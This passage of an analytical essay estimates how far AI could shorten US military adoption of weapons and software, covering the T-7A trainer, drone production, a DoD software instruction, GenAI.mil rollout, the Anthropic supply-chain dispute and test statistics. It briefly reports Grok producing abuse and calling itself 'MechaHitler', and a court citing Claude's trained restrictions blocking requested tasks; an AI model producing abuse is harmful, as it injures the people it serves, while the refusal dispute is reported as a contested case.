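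Sometimes a programme can skip a stage. New guidance software for a drone that units already own needs little or no production, which would cut two years from the ten-year example even if no other stage got faster. The LUCAS programme skipped much of its design stage by copying an Iranian weapon.

A force can also choose weapons that avoid the slow stages. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, uses this argument to answer the bottleneck objection in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026). He says Ukraine, with an economy he puts at 1/125 the size of America's, makes eight million drones a year and aims to double that within a year. American industry "once geared for war", he says, could make hundreds of millions without AGI. Cheap drones also shorten training. Steckler notes that the US Army trains operators of its larger unmanned aircraft for at least a year,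 while its new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks.

Lacey's figures show that drone output can be enormous, but not how long American industry would take to build up production, which is part of the adoption lag. Steckler reports that many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries and controllers, and that Ukraine still relies on Chinese parts after years of trying to do without them. Choosing drones also changes what a force is adopting. An army that buys a million quadcopters instead of a new helicopter may get them much sooner, but it will be no closer to having the helicopter.

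A force might also use the time it saves for something other than speed. Justin Rattner of Intel, in a note printed with a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, pointed out that on larger problems the part that can't run in parallel becomes a negligible share of the work, so using many processors is worthwhile. A weapons office with very fast designers could likewise keep its ten-year schedule and work through fifty designs instead of two, which would give it a better weapon without shortening its adoption lag.

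The broadest reply is that sufficiently capable AI would make all these calculations irrelevant. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to disprove any list of things it supposedly can't do. The group also doubts that caution slows adoption as much as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours after an untested update. X briefly took Grok down, but the group notes that millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned.

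Some soldiers are just as relaxed about failure. One Ukrainian told Steckler, of new equipment that fails at the front, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." He was talking about cheap drones, though, and Steckler found much less tolerance for failure in fully autonomous systems, where more is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. But anyone who forecasts a short military lag on that basis still has to explain how each slow stage would be shortened or avoided. For example, a superhuman designer might find a weapon that existing factories can build next week. That would explain how the two years of production could be cut, whereas saying only that the AI will be very clever would not.

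### Signs that the fixed share is shrinking

History suggests that the share of work that only people can do shrinks slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They calculate that if the list of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then (growth in output beyond what extra workers and machines explain) would not have happened. A forecaster in 1950 who assumed that list was permanent would have been badly wrong. But the share left to people took 73 years to fall from 67% to 19%, much longer than an 11-year weapons programme. The estimates are rough, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to date the automation of each task.

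For weapons, the clearest sign that AI can speed up more stages than analysts assumed would be a programme that finishes sooner than their assumptions allow. Suppose analysts agree in advance that AI can speed up only design in programmes like the ten-year example. If such a programme then finishes in five years, with no war and no change in the rules, they were wrong about the other stages. Agreeing in advance matters because it is easy to decide afterwards that AI could always have helped with testing.

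The trend in the lag across several generations of AI would be more informative than any single programme. If the fixed share is truly fixed, each generation should save less time than the last, and the lag should level off at around six years. If the lag keeps falling by a similar proportion each time, AI must be speeding up stages it previously couldn't, or people must be reorganising those stages.

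A stage can also appear to shrink when its work has only moved elsewhere. If testers replace half of their live trials with simulations and finish a year early, but units then spend a year finding the faults the simulations missed, the adoption lag hasn't changed. So the evidence has to include how often the weapon fails after it reaches units and how long they take to start relying on it. Ukraine's cut in approval times shows that a stage can almost disappear even if it looks fixed in peacetime, but Ukraine was at war and willing to accept more failures. The same cut in a peacetime force, with AI doing the testers' analysis and no rise in failures, would be much stronger evidence that AI can shrink the fixed share.

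## Weapon design, production and supply

Design and production take six of the ten years in the invented programme, so AI has more time to save there than in the other stages. Much of that time goes on desk work, which AI can increasingly do, and the rest goes on obtaining parts and manufacturing.

### From a requirement to a drawing

A programme starts with a requirement, the document in which officers set out what the weapon must do. AI can draft one in minutes, but that may not speed up delivery much. GAO lists overly prescriptive requirements among the causes of slow delivery, and an office that can write requirements with little effort may write more of them.

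Engineers then choose shapes and materials and simulate how the weapon will behave, where AI has made its most striking gains. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gives two examples. An AI weather model called FourCastNet reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, and the paper treats weather as representative of the physics simulations behind modern weapons. Another system found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the old rate of about 2,500 a year. New materials matter for hypersonic missiles, tank armour and stealth.

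Both results come from models built around 2023. By the time of Generous and colleagues' paper in November 2025, NASA had begun using AI to help design complex engineered systems, the big chip companies had changed how they lay out chips, and Google had released an "AI Co-Scientist" whose specialist agents read the literature and design experiments. None of the advances they list is a weapon, and they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they warn that a country with one would keep it secret.

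They expect AI to do best where an answer is easy to check. Half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising code-breaking idea a year for about a million dollars, while an AI system can generate and test a thousand algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. They put shaped charges, explosives moulded to drive a jet of metal through armour, in the same class. That seems optimistic, because running a code-breaking algorithm proves whether it works, but someone still has to cast and fire a shaped charge to test what a simulation predicts.

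Weapon designers also have less data than weather forecasters, who have decades of daily observations. The Army moved its Precision Strike Missile, a ballistic missile with a range of more than 400 kilometres, into production after 11 flight tests. An AI model trained on 11 flights would have to rely heavily on older simulations and data from other missiles.

Even a perfect design may do little to shorten the time it takes to get a new weapon. Generous and colleagues note that modest changes to an existing nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Builders started the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031. A better design would shorten those 11 years only if it made the submarine easier to build.

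### The T-7A trainer

The T-7A Red Hawk, a US Air Force jet for training pilots, was supposed to show what faster design could do. Digital engineering means building a detailed computer model of an aircraft and solving problems in the model before manufacturing begins. According to Air University's *Air Force greenlights T-7A Red Hawk for production following Milestone C* (2026), the T-7A is the first Air Force aircraft designed and manufactured all-digitally, a process intended to streamline development, production and sustainment (keeping the aircraft supplied and repaired). Boeing, its manufacturer, wanted to use the approach for other aircraft. Defense Daily's *Boeing Wants to Scale Up T-7A Red Hawk Approach for Other Planes* describes a plan to build the first few aircraft of each type in simulation to find problems there.

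Boeing won the $9.2 billion contract for the T-7A Red Hawk trainer in September 2018. The Air Force approved low-rate production seven and a half years later, in April 2026, Military Times reported in *Air Force clears T-7A Red Hawk for low-rate production* (2026). The programme is more than two years late, and the Air Force hopes to have 14 jets ready for pilot training in autumn 2027. The decision on full-rate production has slipped from January 2027 to January 2029, according to MiGFlug's *T-7A Full-Rate Production Slips to 2029*, which draws on GAO's latest assessment.

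Slow drafting of the design caused little of this. Military Times blames the ejection seat, flight control software and the supply chain. Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force's T-7 Red Hawk* (2026) adds that mechanics have had to strip parts from some test aircraft to keep others flying, that too few people were available to analyse test results, and that the jet can't yet fly in rain because its outer panels don't seal. Boeing's losses have reached $3.2 billion.

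According to an internal Air Force presentation that Breaking Defense saw, Boeing didn't make sure that its suppliers would provide data on parts whose failure could kill someone, an odd lapse for a digital aircraft. Without that data, the Air Force can't be sure whether those parts meet their specifications or when to inspect them. The first 82 jets, which Boeing is due to build by 2031, will therefore fly with a risk that the Air Force rates as "serious", its second-highest level.

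One person with direct knowledge of the programme told Breaking Defense that the Air Force "has no digital anything for the T-7". Rodney Stevens, the official in charge of the Air Force's training aircraft, replied that digital tools had sped up design and made a quicker way of assembling the jet possible. Both could be right, since a company can design and assemble an aircraft faster without giving its data to the customer.

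The T-7A programme alone can't prove that digital engineering fails. Boeing had agreed to a fixed price and then disputed what the contract required it to supply, and nobody knows how long a conventionally designed T-7A would have taken. The aircraft was also designed before today's AI existed, so it is evidence about faster drawing rather than about AI. A capable AI might have cleared the backlog of test analysis and spotted the gap in the supplier agreements years earlier, but it would have done less about the missing spares.

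GAO reports that few weapon programmes have a full digital twin, a virtual copy of the weapon that is kept up to date with real data. The office behind the Army's Mid-Range Capability, a ground launcher for existing Navy missiles, decided that a twin wasn't worth the time and money at this stage. That may be sensible for a weapon made largely of proven parts. But because so few programmes have twins, AI design tools would reach many of them before the data those tools need is available.

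### After the drawing

After a weapon's design is finished, the manufacturer has to make or buy the tooling (the moulds, jigs and cutting equipment for that weapon), order the parts that take longest to arrive, hire and train workers, and then produce enough weapons to stock military units. The last step can take years, as it has for the Precision Strike Missile. The Army received its first early missiles in September 2023. By mid-2026 it had received nearly 100, and it plans on more than 800 through fiscal year 2030, so stocking units with a missile that already flies is taking about seven years.

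Poor documentation causes some of this delay. According to Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s Slow, Costly Weapons Status Quo*, missing, vague or contradictory instructions for building the missile set back the Army's second Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon battery by six months or more. AI is good at finding contradictions in instructions and drafting clearer ones, so it could plausibly shorten this kind of production delay today, though someone who has built the missile would have to check the result.

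Other delays are harder to shorten. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, which builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that some electronic components for motors come from only two or three suppliers worldwide, often none of them American. His industry also competes with AI data centres for engines, because Caterpillar builds the same engines for ships and for data centres' generators. The AI boom may therefore be delaying the hardware that AI is supposed to help the military deploy.

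Energetic materials, the explosives and propellants in munitions, take time to make. Workers mix solid rocket propellant, cast it into the motor, leave it to cure and inspect it for cracks. AI could suggest a propellant that cures faster, but manufacturers would then have to prove that the new mixture was safe to store and fire, which in the short run could take more time than the faster curing saved.

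### Drones in Ukraine and the United States

Even with weapons as cheap and simple as small drones, an army that wants to use them in large numbers needs steady production more than a large stockpile. Steckler reports that Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day. At that rate, an army would use up a stockpile of a million in under four months.

Steckler gives no figure for annual US drone output, only figures for two programmes. Replicator delivered hundreds of drones, fewer than are used in Ukraine in a day. SkyFoundry, an Army partnership with industry, aims to make and buy millions within two to three years. Because Replicator was only one programme, and most of its drones cost far more than Ukraine's, the gap in total output is smaller than the Replicator comparison implies, though still very large.

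Design explains little of the higher cost of American drones. Chinese drones make up 90% of the American commercial market. The United States relies on China for batteries and for the rare earths in drone motor magnets, and China is on track to control the market for the simple chips that run flight controls and radios. US rules limit the use of Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that components cost "literally 100 times more" as a result. American labour also costs more. Workers at one Ukrainian manufacturer earn about $500 a month on average, while comparable American workers earn over $5,000.

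AI could help engineers design a motor that needs weaker magnets, or adapt a drone to whatever battery is available, but a company would still need a plant to make the motors or the cells. Buying from companies that already have factories may be quicker. SkyFall, a Ukrainian company working with a British partner, won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition. It scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up, on tests that included speed of production.

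AI can shorten the lag more easily by upgrading drones that already exist. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian start-up, sells guidance modules for $300 each. Steckler reports that fitting guidance software to handmade, 3D-printed and factory-made drones takes hours of engineering work. Coding agents could take over this kind of work.

### Logistics and maintenance

Steckler describes the AI the US military uses for logistics as narrow tools that help people process data. He gives figures for how much AI has sped up targeting but none for logistics, so a speed-up estimate for supply would be a guess.

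Data are a problem here too. Software that predicts when a pump will fail, for example, has to learn from records of past pump failures. But in 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, which supplies AI to Army programmes, said the Army's data were scattered and unlabelled. The Navy captures only a tiny percentage of the data from its warships, according to the technology chief of its surface fleet's AI task force.

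Most maintenance AI would also support equipment that units already use well, which is valuable in a war but doesn't shorten the adoption lag. But maintenance AI can shorten the lag by keeping test aircraft flying. Shortages of spare parts and maintenance staff grounded T-7A test jets and contributed to the two-year delay in full-rate production, so better forecasts of which parts would run out might have brought the aircraft to units sooner.

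AI can also help when a weapon first reaches units, because they can't learn to use equipment that is waiting for parts. Breaking Defense's *‘High risk’ sustainment* (2026) reports that the Air Force rated the T-7A's sustainment as "high risk" in March 2026. Poor records of which parts each jet contains had already caused ordering errors. AI could reconcile conflicting records, but it can't recover part numbers that were never recorded.

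Faster design might even lengthen the adoption lag for drones. Steckler says that the supply system needed to track, store and carry large quantities of batteries in harsh conditions doesn't yet exist, and that every additional type of drone adds to the burden. If AI lets ten companies each design a drone in a month, a brigade could end up with ten kinds of battery. An army would have to standardise the parts before it could benefit from fast design.

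### The industrial explosion

All of these limits hold only if people keep building factories at roughly today's speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that very capable AI would make this much faster. Until now, machines have needed people to work with them, so adding more machines eventually stops raising output. If AI can replace human guidance and robots can replace manual labour, factories can make robots that build more factories, and the shortage of labour disappears. They call the result an "industrial explosion" and think output could double every few years, or even every few months.

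They estimate this in two ways. In the first, automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time. The number of factories multiplies by 1.75 every two years, doubling about every 2.5 years. In the second, a robot costs $100,000 and works nearly around the clock, doing the work of five employees who each earn $50,000. After $25,000 a year in running costs, it pays for itself in under six months, and its owner can buy another. They add that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, which suggests to them that self-copying machines might grow faster still.

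The second calculation measures financial payback and leaves out building time. A robot can earn back its price in six months, but its owner can't buy another until a factory has made one. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves put the lead time for new power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years, excluding permits, and their fastest example, Tesla's Shanghai plant, took ten months. Doubling in a few months therefore requires building factories much faster than this or converting existing ones to make robots.

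They concede other physical limits. Today's general-purpose robots are about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person", and people would have to build the first good ones, so growth would start gradually. Permits could slow construction, though they expect military and economic rivalry to push governments to waive them, and any country that did so could soon have most of the world's industry. Using solar power to raise the world's energy supply a hundredfold would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the amount in known and estimated deposits. They answer that better technology could extract copper from poorer rock, use less of it or replace it. Copper would become a limit only late in the expansion, but a military trying to field new weapons would face the limits on robots and construction from the start.

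Industrial growth also has to be very fast to raise weapons output sooner than redirecting existing industry would. A country that makes 10,000 drones a month and wants to make a million a month needs between six and seven doublings. That takes more than 16 years if output doubles every 2.5 years, or a little over three years if it doubles every six months. Ukraine reached hundreds of thousands a month within about four years of the 2022 invasion, using cheap labour and Chinese parts, without an industrial explosion. Output of one product can grow much faster than the whole economy because it needs only a small share of the economy's resources. An industrial explosion would matter more for ships and large missiles, which need more specialised capacity, but only for programmes that reach production after the new factories open.

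### A range and a floor

We can use the ten-year programme to estimate a rough range. As before, assume that its four years of design consist of three years of engineering and one year of waiting for prototype parts. Assume also that its two years of production consist of six months of planning and paperwork and 18 months of tooling, ordering parts and manufacture. A programme's real dates, where available, would be better than these assumed splits.

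In the cautious case, AI makes engineering 1.5 times faster and planning twice as fast, but does not speed up physical work. In the ambitious case, it makes engineering 20 times faster and planning ten times faster. The manufacturer also builds a new plant in ten months, as Tesla did, and produces its first useful batch two months later.

| Step | Today (months) | Cautious (months) | Ambitious (months) |
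|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 36 | 24 | 1.8 |
| Waiting for prototype parts | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Production planning and paperwork | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Tooling, parts and manufacture | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Total | 72 | 57 | 26.4 |

The estimated speed-up is a factor of 1.3 to 3.5 for design, 1.1 to 1.9 for production, and 1.3 to 2.7 for the two together. The T-7A is a reason to lean towards the lower end for complicated aircraft in the next few years, because much of its delay came from parts, suppliers and missing records. AI could even slow the work down if it helps a company rush out a design that it then has to fix after building the hardware. An estimate well above three for new hardware would be justified only with a reason to expect shorter waits, such as robots that make prototype parts in days.

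Even if all the desk work took no time, the ambitious case would still last 24 months, so two years is a reasonable minimum for a new weapon that needs its own factory, as long as construction waits for the finished design. A government that starts building the factory while engineers are still testing prototypes might cut this to about a year, but it would risk having to rebuild the line. For a small drone made from parts already in stock, on an existing line, the minimum is probably a few months, about the time it took to equip the first squadron with LUCAS, a copied design. Equipping a whole army would take longer, and how much longer depends mainly on who makes the batteries and motors.

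## Military software written by AI

AI should shorten the adoption lag most for software, because a new program for equipment that units already own needs no factory. But writing the code is only one step between an officer's request and a unit's use of the program, and much of the rest is people checking, approving and waiting.

### From a request to a classified network

Suppose air planners want to run a program on a classified network to compare flight routes with the latest reports of enemy radars. An office must agree to fund it and find a team to build it. Developers write the code, colleagues read it for mistakes and security holes, and testers scan it with automated tools and try to break into it. The program then needs an authority to operate, the formal security approval that US military software must have before it runs on military networks. The team gathers evidence about how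 it built the program and which weaknesses remain, and an authorising official decides whether to accept the risk. Finally, administrators transfer the program to the classified network, which has no link to the internet, and install it.

AI can greatly shorten coding, write tests, sort through scan results, and draft the evidence for an authority to operate. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that DoD is trying out AI agents on parts of the approval process. Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, thinks AI could do many of the compliance tasks that now require people to type out huge documents. AI does much less to shorten the initial wait for funding, and an official who has to answer for the risk will still want time to read what an agent has written.

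The available figures for this kind of work are hard to turn into a speed-up factor. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, says an AI agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. That is a nearly sevenfold reduction, but he was reporting on his own team's work and didn't specify the workflow. The hours of labour saved also don't show how much sooner the work was finished. Saving 85 hours shortens the schedule by two weeks if one person was doing the work, but by little more than a day if eight people were sharing it.

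The table gives invented figures for the radar program, in weeks. AI makes coding 2.8 times faster and security testing twice as fast. Getting the authority to operate takes 14 weeks today, six to write the documents and eight for officials to read them, ask questions and decide. AI cuts the writing to one week. In the last column, the authorising official also accepts evidence from a software platform that another office has already approved.

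| Step | Today | With AI | With AI and reused approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, funding and finding a team | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Coding | 8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Code review | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Security testing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Authority to operate | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| Installation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 27.9 | 20.9 |

In this example, AI saves about 12 weeks. Reusing the approval without AI would save about as much if it cut the time to get an authority to operate from 14 weeks to two. At least half of that saving would be time that officials now spend reading and deciding, which AI doesn't shorten here. With both AI and a reused approval, the program arrives in about half the time, and the wait at the start and the installation at the end take up more than half of the remaining time. Installation can depend on judgement as well as technology, as when the warship captain put off an AI-based update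 while the Houthis were attacking ships.

### What faster coding does to releases

Civilian studies give a better idea of how much it helps to code faster. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that 802 developers using AI tools submitted 2.09 times their baseline number of pull requests, which are batches of code changes for colleagues to check and merge. METR's older trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, but METR timed people on tasks, whereas He and colleagues counted what developers submitted. The 2.09 figure also depends on how well the baseline represents what the same people would have done without AI, and it includes pull requests that colleagues may reject or send back.

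In results published in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. A release is a version that developers make available to users, so it is closer to fielding than a pull request. As the download figures illustrate, software can be available without more people using it.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of why releases rose so little. A 180% increase means coding went 2.8 times as fast, and a 30% increase means releases came 1.3 times as fast. If each release therefore takes 77% of its old time (1/1.3), AI has saved 23%. Coding 2.8 times as fast saves 64% of coding time (1 − 1/2.8), so coding must have been about 36% of the time behind a release (0.23/0.64). By that estimate, even instant coding would make releases only about 1.6 times as fast.

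The 36% is rough, mainly because the calculation treats higher output as less elapsed time. A team can publish 30% more versions by working on more projects at once, without finishing any of them sooner. It can also put more code into each release, so releases before and after AI may not be comparable. And the 180% is the top of a range, so it may not describe the same typical developer as the 30%. If coding output had only doubled, the same calculation would put coding's share at 46%. A reasonable estimate is that coding takes a third to a half of the time behind civilian releases, with low confidence in both ends. The share is probably lower in military software, since most civilian teams don't need an authority to operate or an installation on an isolated network. In the invented program it is 20%.

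Faster coding can also lengthen the steps after it. For example, reviewers who can check ten changes a week can keep up with developers who submit eight. If AI multiplies the developers' output by 2.09, nearly 17 changes arrive each week and a backlog grows by almost seven a week. After 12 weeks, some 80 changes are waiting, and a new one takes two months to reach a reviewer. A manager who looked only at the developers' doubled output would miss that units were getting their software later. AI reviewers could clear much of that backlog if the rules allowed them to.

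### The September 2026 instruction

The Department of War (as the Trump administration calls DoD) now sets out those rules in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", and developers who use such code remain fully accountable for it. The code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that safety or security depends on.

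That approval sets a minimum time, which depends on how carefully people read the code. An AI agent can write 10,000 lines in an afternoon, but a reviewer who reads, for illustration, 200 lines an hour needs 50 hours to get through them. An agent could help by breaking its work into small changes and explaining each one. A reviewer might also skim and sign, which would shorten the review but leave mistakes for testers or units to find. But *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) notes that staff could be held responsible if things go badly, which gives them a reason to read slowly.

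For less critical code, the instruction requires an explicit review but doesn't specify that a person must do it. A team could presumably let a second AI check a change to a menu, while an engineer reads every change to a flight control system. An estimate for office software should therefore assume a lower minimum time than an estimate for flight control software. Officials also chose to require human approval, so they could relax that requirement in a war or once they trust the tools more.

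Other parts of the instruction may shorten the lag more than permission to code with AI. Authorising officials are to accept standard evidence from approved software platforms instead of repeating the assessment, a practice called reciprocity. The department also wants continuous authorisation, in which officials rely on automated evidence collected continuously as the software changes, instead of leaving security to a final check. Operational testers are to accept the results of validated automated tests, though independent government teams will still run periodic cyber tests. Teams must consider existing software before writing their own. If officials follow all this, routine updates to an approved program could reach users in days, while a program that needs a new platform would still take months.

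The instruction does not apply to software that DoD pays for out of its research and prototype budgets until that software moves into acquisition or use. A prototype team can therefore work quickly with AI and leave the evidence for later. Someone would then have to document, review and perhaps rewrite the code at the handover, so approval would take longer, offsetting part of the time saved in design.

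Developers also can't put non-public code into a generative AI tool unless the tool runs on DoD's own systems and the department has approved it. For DoD's proprietary software, the supplier must also guarantee by contract that government data won't train outside models, and must let the department audit use of the tool. These protections are sensible for weapons code, but they give AI coding tools an adoption lag of their own, because military developers can't get the speed-up a new model offers until the model is approved.

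The instruction directs each part of the department to measure the whole path of its software, from funding and contracting to operational use. Those measurements could eventually make all these estimates less dependent on invented tables. Published before-and-after figures for that path would be much better evidence than counts of code.

### The 30-day rule

The Department of War (2026) issued a strategy on 9 January to shorten the adoption lag for AI models themselves. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. Suppliers' ability to keep that pace is to be a main criterion when the department buys models. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend.

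The strategy lists authorities to operate, along with testing, contracting and hiring rules, as "blockers" to be removed. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In a speech days later, Hegseth presented the same idea as a "SWAT team" that could take problems up to the deputy secretary (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

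The board could excuse a project from a duplicate security assessment, a delay that faster coding can't shorten. But it can't waive the laws that require operational testing, supply funding that Congress hasn't provided, or make a company sign a contract. The strategy also sets no maximum time for granting an authority to operate, so even if an office removed many barriers, no one could tell how much sooner software arrived.

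The best available test of the 30-day rule is GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In his January speech, Hegseth said that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, would go live there later that month. On 9 February, DoD announced that it would add ChatGPT. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to launch there in early July (Konkel and Kelley 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Both products arrived on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Grok was seven months late. ChatGPT took nearly seven months from DoD's announcement, and its last delay alone, from early July to the end of August, was longer than 30 days.

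Some staff may have had Grok before its official launch, since MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described it as already on the platform in February. Connecting a supplier for the first time also involves contracts and security work that later updates can skip, so DoD could have missed the target badly for new suppliers and still met it for new versions of Gemini. DoD doesn't appear to have published figures on whether it met the target. Checking this would take a list of every model these companies have released since January, with the date each became available on each network.

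The network matters because the 31 August versions are approved only for sensitive unclassified data. Edwards reports that tools from suppliers including OpenAI and Google already run at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the security levels for classified work, so the portal's delays don't apply to every route into the department. But a model that reaches office staff within 30 days and intelligence analysts a year later has met the rule only for the office staff.

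Getting an AI tool onto a military network is also an early step in adoption. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that GenAI.mil has had more than 1.7 million unique users, out of over three million staff. That is quick for a department of its size, but the figure counts someone who logged in once the same as someone who uses it all day. Stanley had given the same figure nearly two months earlier, so growth may have slowed, or the department may have reused an old number. ChatGPT's military version began with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, mainly for document-heavy work. These features can help a headquarters write plans and policies, but a chat window is a much weaker coding tool than an agent that can edit and test a whole program.

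### A dispute over terms

DoD had said Anthropic's Claude would join the other three models on GenAI.mil. It didn't, because the company and the department disagreed over what the military could use it for.

According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, DoD began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025, DoD insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. DoD held that a private supplier should not decide how the military uses a tool it has bought.

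After negotiations failed, the administration told agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the US government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries. Contractors also had to cut their commercial ties with the company.

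Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism and rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed out that restrictions trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority reasoned that the department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical system might fail when needed. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that is open about its safety restrictions.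 Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October.

Whichever court was right, the dispute delayed adoption, and better engineering would have done little to prevent that. More than three million people who might have had Claude on GenAI.mil didn't get it. Units that already relied on it had to change tools, which took longer than DoD planned. Kurir's *AI kompanija rekla „ne“ Pentagonu* reports that DoD promised in February to remove Claude by the end of August, but that staff were still using it in late September, including for operations against Iran. DoD confirmed only in early October that it had stopped using Claude.

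DoD hasn't officially explained why the removal overran. One likely reason is that Claude was part of the Maven targeting system, where analysts fed it satellite images and drone footage. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains that tools built into larger systems are slow and difficult to remove (Ubiratã Online, *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, relaying BBC reporting). The January strategy called for systems whose parts the military could replace at commercial speed, but replacing this one took about seven months. AI agents might shorten the technical work next time by rewriting the connections and comparing the new model's answers with the old one's, but analysts would still have to learn where the new model makes mistakes.

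The strategy's remedy is to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, which Hegseth ordered done within 180 days, or by early July. If suppliers accept that clause, the department settles the argument once, before it builds anything around a model. In its guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight expects the clause to conflict with the safety restrictions that AI companies commonly apply. Some suppliers may refuse it, leaving the department with fewer models, while others may sign and then spend months building a separate military version. The conflict could grow as models become capable of more dangerous things, because the military would have more reason to want them without limits and their makers would have more reason to keep some.

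An estimate should treat such a breakdown as a risk rather than add an average delay to every programme. If one programme in ten lost its AI supplier and needed seven months to replace it, the average delay would be about three weeks, but nine would lose no time and the tenth would lose more than AI saved on the whole radar program in the table.

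## Testing and evaluation

Units get a weapon only after it passes its trials, however much time AI saves in design or coding. In the hypothetical ten-year programme, trials take two years. Engineers first run developmental tests to check whether the weapon meets its specification, and fix what breaks. Ordinary crews then use it in operational tests. As Steckler notes, US law requires those tests to take place under "realistic combat conditions", which are slow to arrange.

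### Waiting for jets, ranges and winter

A trial needs a test range with cleared airspace, a working copy of the weapon, instruments to record what happens, a stand-in for the enemy, and people who can judge the result. If any of these is missing, the rest have to wait. Such shortages held up tests of the F-35 fighter in 2023, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a report by the Pentagon's independent testing watchdog, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The jets set aside for operational tests could perform all their missions only 9% of the time. DOT&E approved just four weapon trials of one software update, partly because the test jets lacked recording instruments. Four cyber tests slipped into the next fiscal year because test teams or equipment weren't ready.

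Weather adds delays that better scheduling cannot remove. Testers took the F-35 to an extremely cold location in January and February 2018, and a team that misses the winter may wait most of a year for the next one.

The enemy also adapts while testers work. Ukrainian drone operators told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, that each side often finds ways to trick the other's AI models in less than a week. CSIS's *Closing the Loop* reports that putting tyres on top of a tank can be enough to confuse recognition software. A three-month trial can therefore produce accurate results about a threat that no longer exists. Testing against too mild a threat is equally misleading. Steckler blames limited early testing for the Switchblade drone's poor performance against jamming in Ukraine.

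### Why rare failures need thousands of trials

Suppose commanders want to know that a drone's guidance software hits the wrong target less than once in 1,000 flights. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 flights without a failure would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 3,000 clean flights, testers can say with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000. At 20 flights a week, a test range would need 150 weeks, or nearly three years, to complete them.

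A shortcut called the rule of three gives similar answers for any large number of trials. If n trials produce no failures, they rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n.

| Clean trials in a row | Time at 20 a week | Failure rate they rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 week | Above about 14% |
| 86 | 30 days | Above about 3.5% |
| 300 | 15 weeks | Above about 1% |
| 3,000 | 150 weeks | Above about 0.1% |

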